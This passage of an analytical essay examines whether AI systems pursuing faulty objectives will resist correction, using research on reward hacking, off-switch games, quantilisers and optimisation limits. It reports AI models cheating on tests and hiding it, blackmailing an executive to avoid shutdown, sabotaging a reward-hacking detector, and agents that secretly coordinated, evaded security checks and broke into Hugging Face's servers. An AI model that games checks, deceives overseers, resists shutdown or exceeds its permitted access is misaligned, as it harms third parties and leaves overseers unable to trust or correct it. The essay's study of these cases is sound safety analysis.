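| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

On a single test, then, a model that fails once in a hundred attempts counts as 99 per cent incoherent, even if that one failure was the result of a careful plan. In the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers replied that a deceptive machine would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about the same wrong outcome. That is true only of a machine that misbehaves on most attempts at a task.

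The arithmetic does not explain away the main finding, because the long and short attempts were about equally accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that, for many questions, a long chain of reasoning can plausibly support more of the possible answers than a short one can. This might explain the finding, since the scatter would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

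RobertM also complained that the paper overstated the effect of size, since in most of the experiments larger models were no less consistent than smaller ones. The researcher answered that greater intelligence went with less consistent errors in two settings out of three. One was the imitation task with small networks. The other was a survey of opinion, in which separate groups of people ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organisations by intelligence and by coherence. The researchers accepted that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that their blog post had overstated what the results mean for superintelligence, and they revised the post.

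The models in the study date from mid-2025, and their successors can stay on course for much longer. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model's predicted success rate falls to 50 per cent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. This doesn't contradict the study, which is about the pattern of a model's failures rather than their number, but it does show that models can do long pieces of work despite their tendency to wander.

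Incoherence may also be easier to fix than it looks. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes a model that loses track of something it read earlier, one that never checks for a danger, and one that understands the situation and chooses badly. The essay predicts that losing track causes most of the scatter in long tasks, and proposes testing this by repeating the forgotten information just before the model decides. If the prediction is right, many of these models had a sensible aim and forgot part of it. Better memory would then make them more consistent, but it would also make a model with a bad aim more consistent.

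A further limit of the study is that Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear targets, such as the right answer or a passed test, which they believe involved no serious misspecification. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people intended. They expect variance and the first kind of bias to shrink as models improve, and they worry that the second kind would come to dominate in tasks with a badly specified objective. Their results therefore count much more against Yudkowsky's reading of the paperclip story, in which nobody chose the goal, than against the reading in which somebody chose it badly.

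### If the goal is learned, mixed or unstable

Premise 4 does not require the machine to have the objective its designers wrote, because a machine has as much reason to protect a goal that nobody chose as one that somebody did. The argument for Premise 3 changes more. According to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, whatever a machine's objective leaves out falls to its lowest level. If the machine pursues something other than its written objective, people can't tell what is at risk by reading what was written, which makes the outcome harder to predict but does not make it safer.

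Modern training also tends to produce a mixture of aims. Maier and colleagues point out that developers train a model in several stages with different and partly conflicting objectives. A mixture can limit the harm, as it did for the recommender, which still did well when its designers gave diversity and well-being only half the correct weight. It can also remove a machine's reason to resist shutdown, since an aversion to tampering would count against the coffee robot disabling its off switch. But a machine can maximise a fixed mixture as relentlessly as a single goal, and a mild aversion would not stop it from disabling the switch if the task were valuable enough.

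Instability weakens the argument more, because taking power from people would presumably require a long plan. If a plan has 50 steps and the machine has a 5 per cent chance of permanently abandoning it at each one, the machine would finish less than 8 per cent of the time. But the same instability would ruin most of the long projects that customers want to pay for, so developers have a strong reason to remove it. They have no obvious way to do that for useful plans without also doing it for harmful ones.

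Until they succeed, a machine with unstable aims could still cause the kind of disaster that worried Wiener, doing irreversible harm before anyone can step in. A machine in charge of a power station could cause a meltdown without a lasting goal, though it would then have no lasting reason to stop people from switching it off.

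## What AI agents have done to reach a stated objective

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. They used the points as the reward, assuming that an agent with a high score would also race well. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets whenever they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20 per cent more than human players. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an account of a much more serious case, still uses the boat to illustrate reward hacking.

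The boat is a clear example of a faulty proxy, but it is little evidence for the rest of the argument. Nobody was harmed, and the researchers could change the reward at any time. The agent also learned by trial and error and had no concept of a race. Language models have learned what people usually mean by a race or a test, so their cheating is better evidence about whether a machine that understands an instruction will follow it.

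### Cheating at chess and on software tests

In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) told language models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess program that no person can beat. The models could run commands on the computer that hosted the game, and some used this access to try to cheat, for example by altering the record of the position. In the early results, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 per cent of its games and DeepSeek's R1 in 11 per cent. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated only after the researchers told them that ordinary play would not work.

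In one game, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, and not necessarily to win fairly. It evidently distinguished the two, so it had not misunderstood chess. But the instruction left something out, since "win" normally means "win by the rules". A person given an unbeatable opponent and free use of the computer might also wonder whether the real test was to find another way to win. The experiment shows that some models will use methods nobody ruled out, at least when doing so hurts no one.

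In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model, than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited faults in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done.

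METR normally counts an attempt that involves cheating as a failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting those attempts as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. R&D World quotes METR as saying that it does not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement.

The model almost certainly cheated on many of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a capable model, because the estimate would otherwise have varied much less. Passing the automatic check failed as a proxy for doing the work, and the time horizon failed as a proxy for ability. The cheating damaged only METR's measurement. The attempts to hide it are more relevant to Premise 4, because people can correct only what they detect. METR's figures cover only the cheating it found, and OpenAI's communications and legal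 staff had to approve METR's post.

### Blackmail in an invented company

In *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, the AI developer Anthropic gave 16 language models from several companies control of an email account at an invented firm. In the best-known version, the model learns from emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that afternoon. In some versions, Anthropic also gave the model a goal, such as promoting American industry, that conflicted with the firm's new strategy.

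Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of attempts when a strategy conflicted with their goal and they faced replacement by a system with different goals. The rate was 80 per cent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta and 79 per cent for DeepSeek's R1. In a more extreme version, an accident traps the executive in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model can cancel the automatic call for help. Most of the models were willing to cancel it, which would kill him in the story.

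Anthropic varied the conditions to find out what caused this behaviour. When models faced neither a conflict with their goal nor a threat of replacement, they did their job without harming anyone. Either one alone was enough to make some models misbehave. For example, some leaked confidential documents to a rival when the firm's strategy conflicted with their goal, even though nobody planned to replace them.

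These results are the most direct evidence so far that a model may act against people who threaten its goal. They have little to do with Goodhart's law, since promoting American industry was the goal that Anthropic assigned. Some models resorted to blackmail even when their replacement would have had the same goal. This fits the theory of resistance badly, because by Bostrom's reasoning a machine that cares only about its goal loses little by being replaced in that case. The models may have been protecting themselves for some other reason, or imitating what a threatened character would do.

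Critics called the scenario contrived, and Anthropic conceded much of this. It had deliberately closed off less harmful ways for the model to protect its goal. It had also put the affair and the shutdown close together in a short set of emails, which may have suggested that the model should use one to prevent the other. Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. Because the scenario left the model so few options, the blackmail rates cannot be used to estimate how often a deployed model would do the same.

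The models may also have recognised a test and played along. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the attempts where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test. This counts against the idea that it misbehaved only because it recognised the test. But a model playing a role might also write that the situation was real, so the comparison doesn't rule out role-play.

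### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a later study at Anthropic, examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were open to these cheats. The model learned to cheat on these tasks.

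At about the same point in training, the model began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of attempts. It also cooperated with fictional criminals. When someone asked about its goals, it often planned in its private reasoning to appear better behaved than it was. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

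During training, the researchers told some copies of the model that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. Those copies cheated just as much, but showed 75 to 90 per cent less of the other misbehaviour. The reward was equally faulty in both cases, so the difference must have come from what the cheating meant in context. Plausibly, a model that cheats against its instructions learns to behave like a character who breaks rules, while a model with permission does not.

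A faulty proxy can therefore do harm in a way that the glassworks story leaves out. Rewarding one kind of bad behaviour led indirectly to others, including sabotage of a tool that people could have used to correct the model, even though the sabotage did not increase the reward. Because the researchers supplied the cheats and chose tasks where they would work, the study does not show how often this happens in normal training.

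### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test that OpenAI thought it was running in an isolated environment. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the agents' behaviour from about 1,300 transcripts and the messages the agents had sent each other. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety.

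The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent is given a description of a weakness in a program and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a *flag*. The instructions said an agent would fail if it used any other method, but its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. According to OpenAI, these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages.

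OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Some agents that got stuck discovered they could leave messages for others through a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the weakness.

The agents could have submitted these flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flags. But some had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found the flag. They spent days looking for ways to get past this check, which did not exist. They tried to swap the programs for easier ones and to falsify the records of their actions.

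On 11 July, the search for clues turned into a large-scale attack on Hugging Face involving about 700 agents. They gained control of dozens of the company's servers and took passwords and some private data. OpenAI points out that none of this improved the agents' scores.

Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, after having an AI model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Early accounts had described the agents as looking for the answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for information that would help them pass the test.

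| Reason for joining | Agents that mentioned it, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or records. These numbers are rough, because the two motives overlap and the investigators had no time to check the classifications closely. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, although it had powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, with an unreleased research model powering nearly all the others. They warn that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it read.

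The agents often wrote that the attack went beyond their task. One acknowledged this but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused to take part, and one persuaded another not to email the owner of a dataset, because that would be manipulative. None alerted a person, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it.

OpenAI's objective was a faulty proxy because the scorer accepted a flag however an agent had found it. The agents did the damage because they thought the scorer was stricter than it was. If they had known how easy it was to satisfy, they would have had much less reason to attack anyone. A stricter measure may stop simple cheating but give an agent capable of more elaborate cheating a reason to interfere with the measurement.

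### How the incident compares with the stories

Among the stories, the one about a machine that seizes its own reward signal is closest to what the agents did. The agents also collected things useful for many purposes, such as passwords and access to other computers, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. OpenAI found that some of them stopped thinking about their own tasks and gathered capabilities for the group.

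In other respects, the agents were unlike the paperclip maker. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks so that others could learn from the results. One agent agreed to end its run early after others urged it to, even though it had a very large budget of computing time left. Several of the volunteers thought the scorer would fail them anyway, so they had little to lose, but a machine that cared only about its own score would still have gained nothing by helping.

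The agents also did not behave like the "hot mess" that Hägele and colleagues describe, since over 90 per cent of those that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours joined the attack. But their decisions were not independent, because each agent could read what the others were doing. This may have kept the group on course when a single agent would have wandered.

There is less evidence that the agents resisted correction. They often tried to get past automated security checks at both companies, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions they had disguised, though only in small tests. The disguises were meant to fool the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found few signs that the agents tried to hide from people. When Hugging Face locked the agents out, some wrote that they would wait for access to return. The main findings include no agent that tried to stop people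 from switching it off or changing its goal. But the investigation did not cover the following week, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Wiener's warning describes the incident better than Bostrom's. OpenAI could stop the agents, and did so once it understood what they were doing, but it was slow to understand. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier signs and failed to act on others. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that on 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, the company connected them to the attack.

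Maier and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers were already observing precursors of a loss of control. The incident supports their prediction that optimisation will favour systems that get round controls. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service that agents had been misusing and blocked some of their routes to it. Within two days, a new batch of agents found another way to exchange messages. The research model had been in training while the earlier messages were accessible, so it may have learned to look for such channels.

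OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and so does one of the outside investigators in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence. The table compares the incident with the other cases.

| Case | Faulty proxy? | Harm to others? | Resistance to correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Yes | No | No |
| Chess | Partly. "Win" left out the rules. | No | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's software tests | Yes | No, though it spoiled a measurement | Slight. The model tried to hide its cheating. |
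| Invented company | No | Only in the story | Yes, in the story |
| Model trained on tasks open to cheating | Yes | Only in tests | Yes, in tests |
| Hugging Face | Yes, but the agents didn't know it | Yes | Partly. Agents evaded security checks, but apparently not shutdown. |

No case has a plain "yes" in all three columns. Agents resisted being stopped most clearly in tests that researchers designed to provoke or detect such resistance. In the one case with real victims, the agents seem to have resisted little.

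### Rival explanations

Runaway pursuit of an objective is only one possible explanation for these cases. OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face incident and put much of the blame on training that rewarded rule-breaking. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but its tools could not set the time. The agent gained more control over the computer than OpenAI had intended, changed the time and received its reward. The company found that such behaviour became more common during one of the research model's training runs. OpenAI had also trained the model to be highly persistent.

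If this is right, the agents may have been repeating behavior that had been rewarded before, without aiming for a high score. That would fit Turner's view of how reward affects a machine and explain why they carried on for days after finding the correct flags. The evidence is suggestive, but two things can increase together during training without one causing the other.

The agents may also have been role-playing. Language models learn from many stories about hackers, conspiracies and computers that resist being shut down, and a situation that resembles one of these stories may prompt them to continue it. This could easily explain the behaviour at the invented company. At Hugging Face, the agents called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", and announced their discoveries in capital letters. Role-playing agents could still do harm, because an agent that plays a hacker on real servers is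 hacking them. But their behaviour would depend more on how a situation looks than on what they have to gain.

Poor containment explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why they tried to get out or why so few turned back. OpenAI had turned off many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it was not monitoring their reasoning during these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

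Unclear instructions explain the chess result well but the Hugging Face case poorly. ExploitGym's instructions specified the only acceptable method, and one agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server". Other agents caused confusion later. One agent had decided against running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated the message as permission. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents but had not taught them well enough whose instructions to distrust.

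The agents also had no good way to give up. OpenAI found that they were more likely to join in on harder tasks and when they had more time to work. It now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

After the incident, OpenAI tested how often models compromised outside systems when given the instructions and supporting software from its commercial products. The rate could fall to less than a hundredth of its earlier level, so the behaviour depends heavily on the setting. But the test changed the instructions and software together, so the effect of each is unknown. Better instructions could also work in several ways, by clearing up a misunderstanding, suggesting a more responsible character or suppressing a habit, and the test doesn't distinguish between them.

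Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time, in a sealed environment with imitation companies to attack.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of a high score | Tell agents that the scorer checks only the flag | They submit the flag and stop |
| Training on rule-breaking | Train two copies of a model, one of them without the tasks where cheating paid | The copy that never gained from cheating rarely breaks out |
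| Role-play | Present the same facts in dull language, with no swarm, affair or countdown | Misbehaviour falls sharply |
| Unclear instructions | State that outside systems are off limits and that agents may report an impossible task | Agents stay within bounds or report the task |
| Poor containment | Remove the easy ways out, then count attempts as well as successes | Agents stop trying to get out |

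More than one of these results could be positive, because the explanations are compatible. For example, training might teach a habit of cheating that appears only when a task is impossible and other agents are cheating too. The first experiment is the most relevant to the argument about runaway goals. An agent that stopped as soon as it could be sure of a perfect score would be pursuing the score, whereas one that kept attacking would have some other aim or none.

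METR has called for investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's remedies address the cause. The Decoder reports that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, and the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done anything worse. They could not run experiments on the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

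## Revisable goals and limited optimisation

The full argument depends on a machine that keeps one goal and pursues it as hard as it can. Researchers have proposed letting people change the goal while the machine is working, or leaving the faulty goal in place but limiting how hard the machine pursues it.

### Updating the objective

The theorem that neglected attributes fall to their lowest possible values assumes that people set the objective once and never change it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study what happens if people inspect the world at regular intervals and then keep the objective, replace it or switch the machine off. Their case for Premise 3 depends on a fixed goal, which this second setting removes.

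Regular inspections are not enough by themselves. In the worst case, the machine wrecks something its objective leaves out, for a minute gain, before anyone first looks. People who wanted a guarantee against this would have to switch the machine off immediately, and would gain nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better guarantee by adding three conditions:

- The machine is *efficient*, meaning that it lowers a neglected attribute only to free resources for something its objective rewards.
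- It changes the world slowly compared with the time between inspections.
- It does not hinder people from changing its objective.

People must also choose each objective well. An attribute's *sensitivity* is roughly how much utility rises for each extra unit of resources put into it. If the objective covers the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity, an efficient machine moves resources to where they do more good, so small gains in its score also benefit people. When the order of sensitivities changes, people write a new objective.

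In the recommender example, an attribute at level x has a sensitivity of 1/(2x), so the scarcest attributes matter most. Revenue and quality start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, so the designers' objective covers the right two attributes, revenue and quality. The designers don't need to step in until all four attributes reach 5, when utility peaks at 20.

The guarantee can stop applying before the designers reach the best state. Suppose that three attributes stand at 4 and the fourth at 7.21, for a utility of 19.2. An objective that covers only two attributes must leave out at least one of the three scarce ones, and the machine might take resources from it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the designers can improve on this state if the machine also leaves every unmentioned attribute as it is. In each round, the designers name the most and least sensitive attributes, and the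 machine evens them out. The first round turns 7.21 and 4 into 5.83 each, and two more rounds bring all four attributes to 5.

These results require the designers to know how much well-being there is and what more of it would be worth, even though they left it out because it was hard to measure. The condition about speed is close to Wiener's, and real developers may not meet it, as OpenAI's slowness to notice the Hugging Face attack suggests. The last condition assumes that Premise 4 is false, so the result is not an argument against that premise.

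### A machine that is unsure what people want

Stuart Russell's proposal would give the machine a reason to accept correction, which contradicts the first half of Premise 4. The machine's aim is to do what people want, but it starts out unsure what that is and treats their behaviour as evidence. It would therefore take shutdown as a sign that it had been about to do something wrong, whereas Russell's coffee robot treats shutdown as an accident, like a lightning strike.

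*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, analyses a simple version. A robot is considering an action that would be worth U to a person. It can bypass the off switch and act at once; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits for a person who knows what she wants, she will allow the action only when it is good, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot leaves the switch alone because letting her decide has the higher expected value.

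Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Besides uncertainty, this result requires that the robot can learn from the person. Otherwise, the robot would act on the average value of 2, just as it would if it were certain of that value.

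But people make mistakes. Let p be the robot's confidence that the action is good, and e the chance that the person makes the wrong choice. With the same values of 10 and −10, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p − e). Waiting beats acting only if

e < 1 − p

The robot therefore defers to the person only if it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

| Robot's confidence (p) | Person's error rate (e) | Value of acting | Value of waiting | What the robot does |
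|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2 | 6 | Waits |
| 60% | 20% | 2 | 4 | Waits |
| 99% | 0% | 9.8 | 9.9 | Waits |
| 99% | 5% | 9.8 | 9.4 | Acts |
| 100% | 0% | 10 | 10 | Either |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the same tension remains. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. For example, they say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

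Making the robot extremely unsure of itself doesn't solve the problem. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues exaggerated the robot's uncertainty, it deferred more but did less good for its owner, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a fine balance between a robot that resists shutdown and one that is too inefficient to be useful.

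In the game, the person's decision is also the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what the person wants and then decide for itself. Even without other sources, the robot has less reason to wait for the person's decision as it becomes more confident, though this does little harm if its confidence is justified.

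### Doubt about the wrong thing

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a robot whose confidence is not justified. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the broader framework behind the off-switch game, in which a machine learns what a person wants by observing her.)

Carey's robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the person knows which, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The robot is meant to have the formula but not the value of θ, which gives it the kind of doubt that Russell recommends. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error and the robot uses 2 + 52θ. It then values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it will choose the risky action whatever it learns about θ.

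The bad value of θ occurs in 5 per cent of cases, and a faulty robot then loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The gain in the other cases is at most 2, so the average is negative whatever orders the person gives. An off switch doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to obey it. The faulty robot would ignore it, because it values shutdown at 0 and carrying on at 2 or more. The robot is uncertain about its goal, but the possibilities it considers don't include the programmer's mistake.

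Suppose instead that the designers build the robot so that it must shut down when told to. The person can now order the safe action and switch off any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But Carey points out that a faulty robot will avoid the situations in which the switch works, if it can. A large reward for shutting down would make sound robots shut down as well. A reward that exactly matches what the robot would otherwise have expected leaves it indifferent at the switch, and it can then avoid the switch altogether for a trivial advantage, such as a use for the switch's parts.

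A sign error is an extreme mistake, and Carey chose the loss of 50 to make the average negative. His main point depends on neither, because any mistake that makes the robot sure of something false could have a similar effect. He recommends a small, simple shutdown module whose code people can check rigorously, and which works even if the rest of the machine has serious errors. The machine must also have no incentive to remove the module. Carey thinks describing such a system is feasible, but he does not construct one.

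The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that researchers have disagreed about whether ignoring a shutdown command is a fault in a machine when people are likely to be mistaken. The example of the toddler in the car suggests that it sometimes isn't. But the machine has to judge who is mistaken using beliefs that may themselves be wrong.

*Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine of this kind will shut down when it should if four conditions hold. Two of them are that people never ask for shutdown when carrying on would be better, and that the machine knows everything those people observed before they decided. The second condition fails whenever somebody notices a danger the machine has missed, and being able to act on such a danger is one of the best reasons to have an off switch.

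Russell's proposal therefore weakens Premise 4 without refuting it. It shows that a capable machine need not have a reason to resist, provided its designers allowed for the mistakes they actually made.

### Choosing at random from the best actions

Another approach is to deny Premise 5 while accepting that the objective is wrong and that the machine may never correct it. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016), which Marklund and colleagues cite as work on limiting optimisation, describes a machine designed not to look for the highest-scoring action.

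A *quantiliser* starts from a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, for example how likely a competent person would be to take it. The machine ranks the actions by its objective and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. If q is 1 per cent and the base distribution describes a competent person, the machine acts as that person would in the best 1 per cent of cases, as judged by the faulty objective.

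This puts a limit on the harm. Write b(a) for the base probability of an action a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantiliser chooses it. The actions it keeps have a total probability of q, so the machine must divide their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. It gives every other action a probability of 0. For every action, then,

Q(a) ≤ b(a)/q

Let h(a) be the harm the action does, which is never negative. If we multiply both sides by h(a) and add up over all the actions, we get

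expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ (expected harm from the base distribution)/q

Suppose that one plan in 100,000 causes £10 million of damage and the others cause none. Picking a plan at random from the base distribution would cause £100 of damage on average. A quantiliser with q at 1 per cent would cause at most £10,000 on average, even if every disastrous plan were among the top 1 per cent. If a disastrous plan had the highest score, a machine that maximised the score would choose it every time and cause £10 million of damage.

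The limit holds however bad the objective is, even if nobody knows how it fails. It also handles the request for ten paperclips fairly well, since hardly anyone would respond by building an enormous computer to check the count. Best-of-n sampling, which Gao and colleagues used in their experiments, gives similar protection because choosing the best of n answers makes any particular answer at most n times as likely as before.

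The protection weakens as q gets smaller. With q at one in 100,000, the limit on expected damage rises to £10 million, which is too high to be useful. The protection also weakens with repetition. If the machine makes 1,000 independent choices, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent.

A quantiliser's safety also depends on its base distribution being safe. Programmers often write software that searches for the highest score, so a quantiliser that imitates programmers might write an ordinary maximiser and run it. The base distribution limits what the quantiliser can achieve as well. If almost nobody would think of the plan that cures a disease, a quantiliser with a safe value of q will almost never choose it.

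### When to stop

Instead of having the system choose actions at random, developers could stop the optimisation before it does harm. Karwowski and colleagues work out when to stop from the geometry of their small decision problems, where each reward function corresponds to a direction. Their rule needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy's direction and the true goal's. The optimiser should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour, as a share of the greatest possible gain, falls below the sine of that limit.

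The man in the field wants to go north, but his instructions are to go east-north-east, 67.5 degrees away. The sine of 67.5° is about 0.92. While he walks straight across the field, each metre takes him a full metre in the instructed direction. This is more than 0.92, so he carries on. If he turned south-east along the wall, each metre would take him only 0.38 metres in the instructed direction. This is less than 0.92, so under the rule he stops at the wall, before he starts moving south.

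Someone who moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction makes progress of cos φ on the proxy per unit of distance. If φ and θ add up to more than 90 degrees, which happens exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ, the movement sets back at least one possible true goal within θ of the proxy.

When Karwowski and colleagues tried the rule on their artificial problems, it prevented every fall in true reward, but it also gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of problem. The rule is pessimistic because it stops as soon as reward would fall under any goal compatible with θ, even if it would keep rising under most of them.

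If the true angle is larger than θ, the rule may give no protection. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements or from the amount of data behind a learned reward. An estimate based on familiar situations could easily be too low for a machine that moves beyond them. The rule also requires a record of how often the machine takes each action in each state, which is hard to estimate in large problems.

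Early stopping is consistent with Premise 2, which is about what happens when a machine optimises "hard enough". Early stopping is meant to keep the machine from optimising that hard.

### The right amount of capability

Marklund and colleagues also reach a result, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*, that is more hopeful than their theorem about catastrophe might suggest. However little information people provide about their wishes, some combination of objective and limit on optimisation gives a better outcome than the designers' starting point. This requires only that, among the behaviours that look equally promising at the start, some might turn out better than others.

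The limit in their model is a penalty for departing from the starting behaviour. The machine maximises

λ × (expected proxy score) − (Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting behaviour)

where λ measures optimisation pressure. In effect, the machine takes the starting probability of each plan, multiplies it by e raised to the power of λ times the plan's expected score, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

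Suppose one plan in ten is good, with a score of 1 and a true value of 1. Nearly all the others do nothing and score 0. A tiny share are disasters that score 2 but have a true value of −1,000.

| Optimisation pressure (λ) | Average true value if one plan in a million is a disaster | Average true value if one plan in a billion is a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 5 | −0.46 | 0.94 |
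| 7 | −9.8 | 0.98 |
| 10 | −180 | 0.78 |
| 15 | −970 | −31 |

In both cases, moderate pressure does much better than none and strong pressure ends in disaster. But a limit of 7 is close to ideal in one case and far too high in the other. Goldilocks' Law shows that a suitable limit exists but not how to find it, and the gain may be tiny.

Developers already use limits of this kind when they train language models by reinforcement learning. They often penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, or stop training early. Marklund and colleagues warn that such limits also reduce what a system can achieve. They hope that continually updating the objective would lower the risk without the same loss, but they leave this to future work.

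Even if all five premises are true, developers could decide not to build machines capable enough for the conclusion to apply.

### Setting a limit without knowing where the danger is

Maier and colleagues argue that such a limit is necessary because nobody can know in advance where further optimisation becomes harmful, or how capable a system must be to escape human control. They say developers should either stop optimising early enough to leave a safety margin or restrict the model's capacity so that it cannot improve beyond a certain point.

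But the same ignorance makes it hard to choose the limit. A driver in thick fog who knows there is a cliff ahead has good reason to stop, but he can't leave a margin of 100 metres without knowing where the edge is. Maier and colleagues offer no way to calculate how large the margin should be or how much capacity is safe. Without one, people could set the limit too high and be falsely reassured, or set it too low and give up benefits for no gain in safety.

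Developers could raise the pressure a little at a time and check the results. This works if problems appear early and people can undo them. But in the table's middle column, when λ is 5, the average result is already worse than at the start, while only about one choice in 700 is a disaster. Someone who tested 500 choices would have an even chance of seeing no disasters. Their results would then average about 0.94, better than at any lower pressure, and they would seem to have good reason to raise the pressure further.

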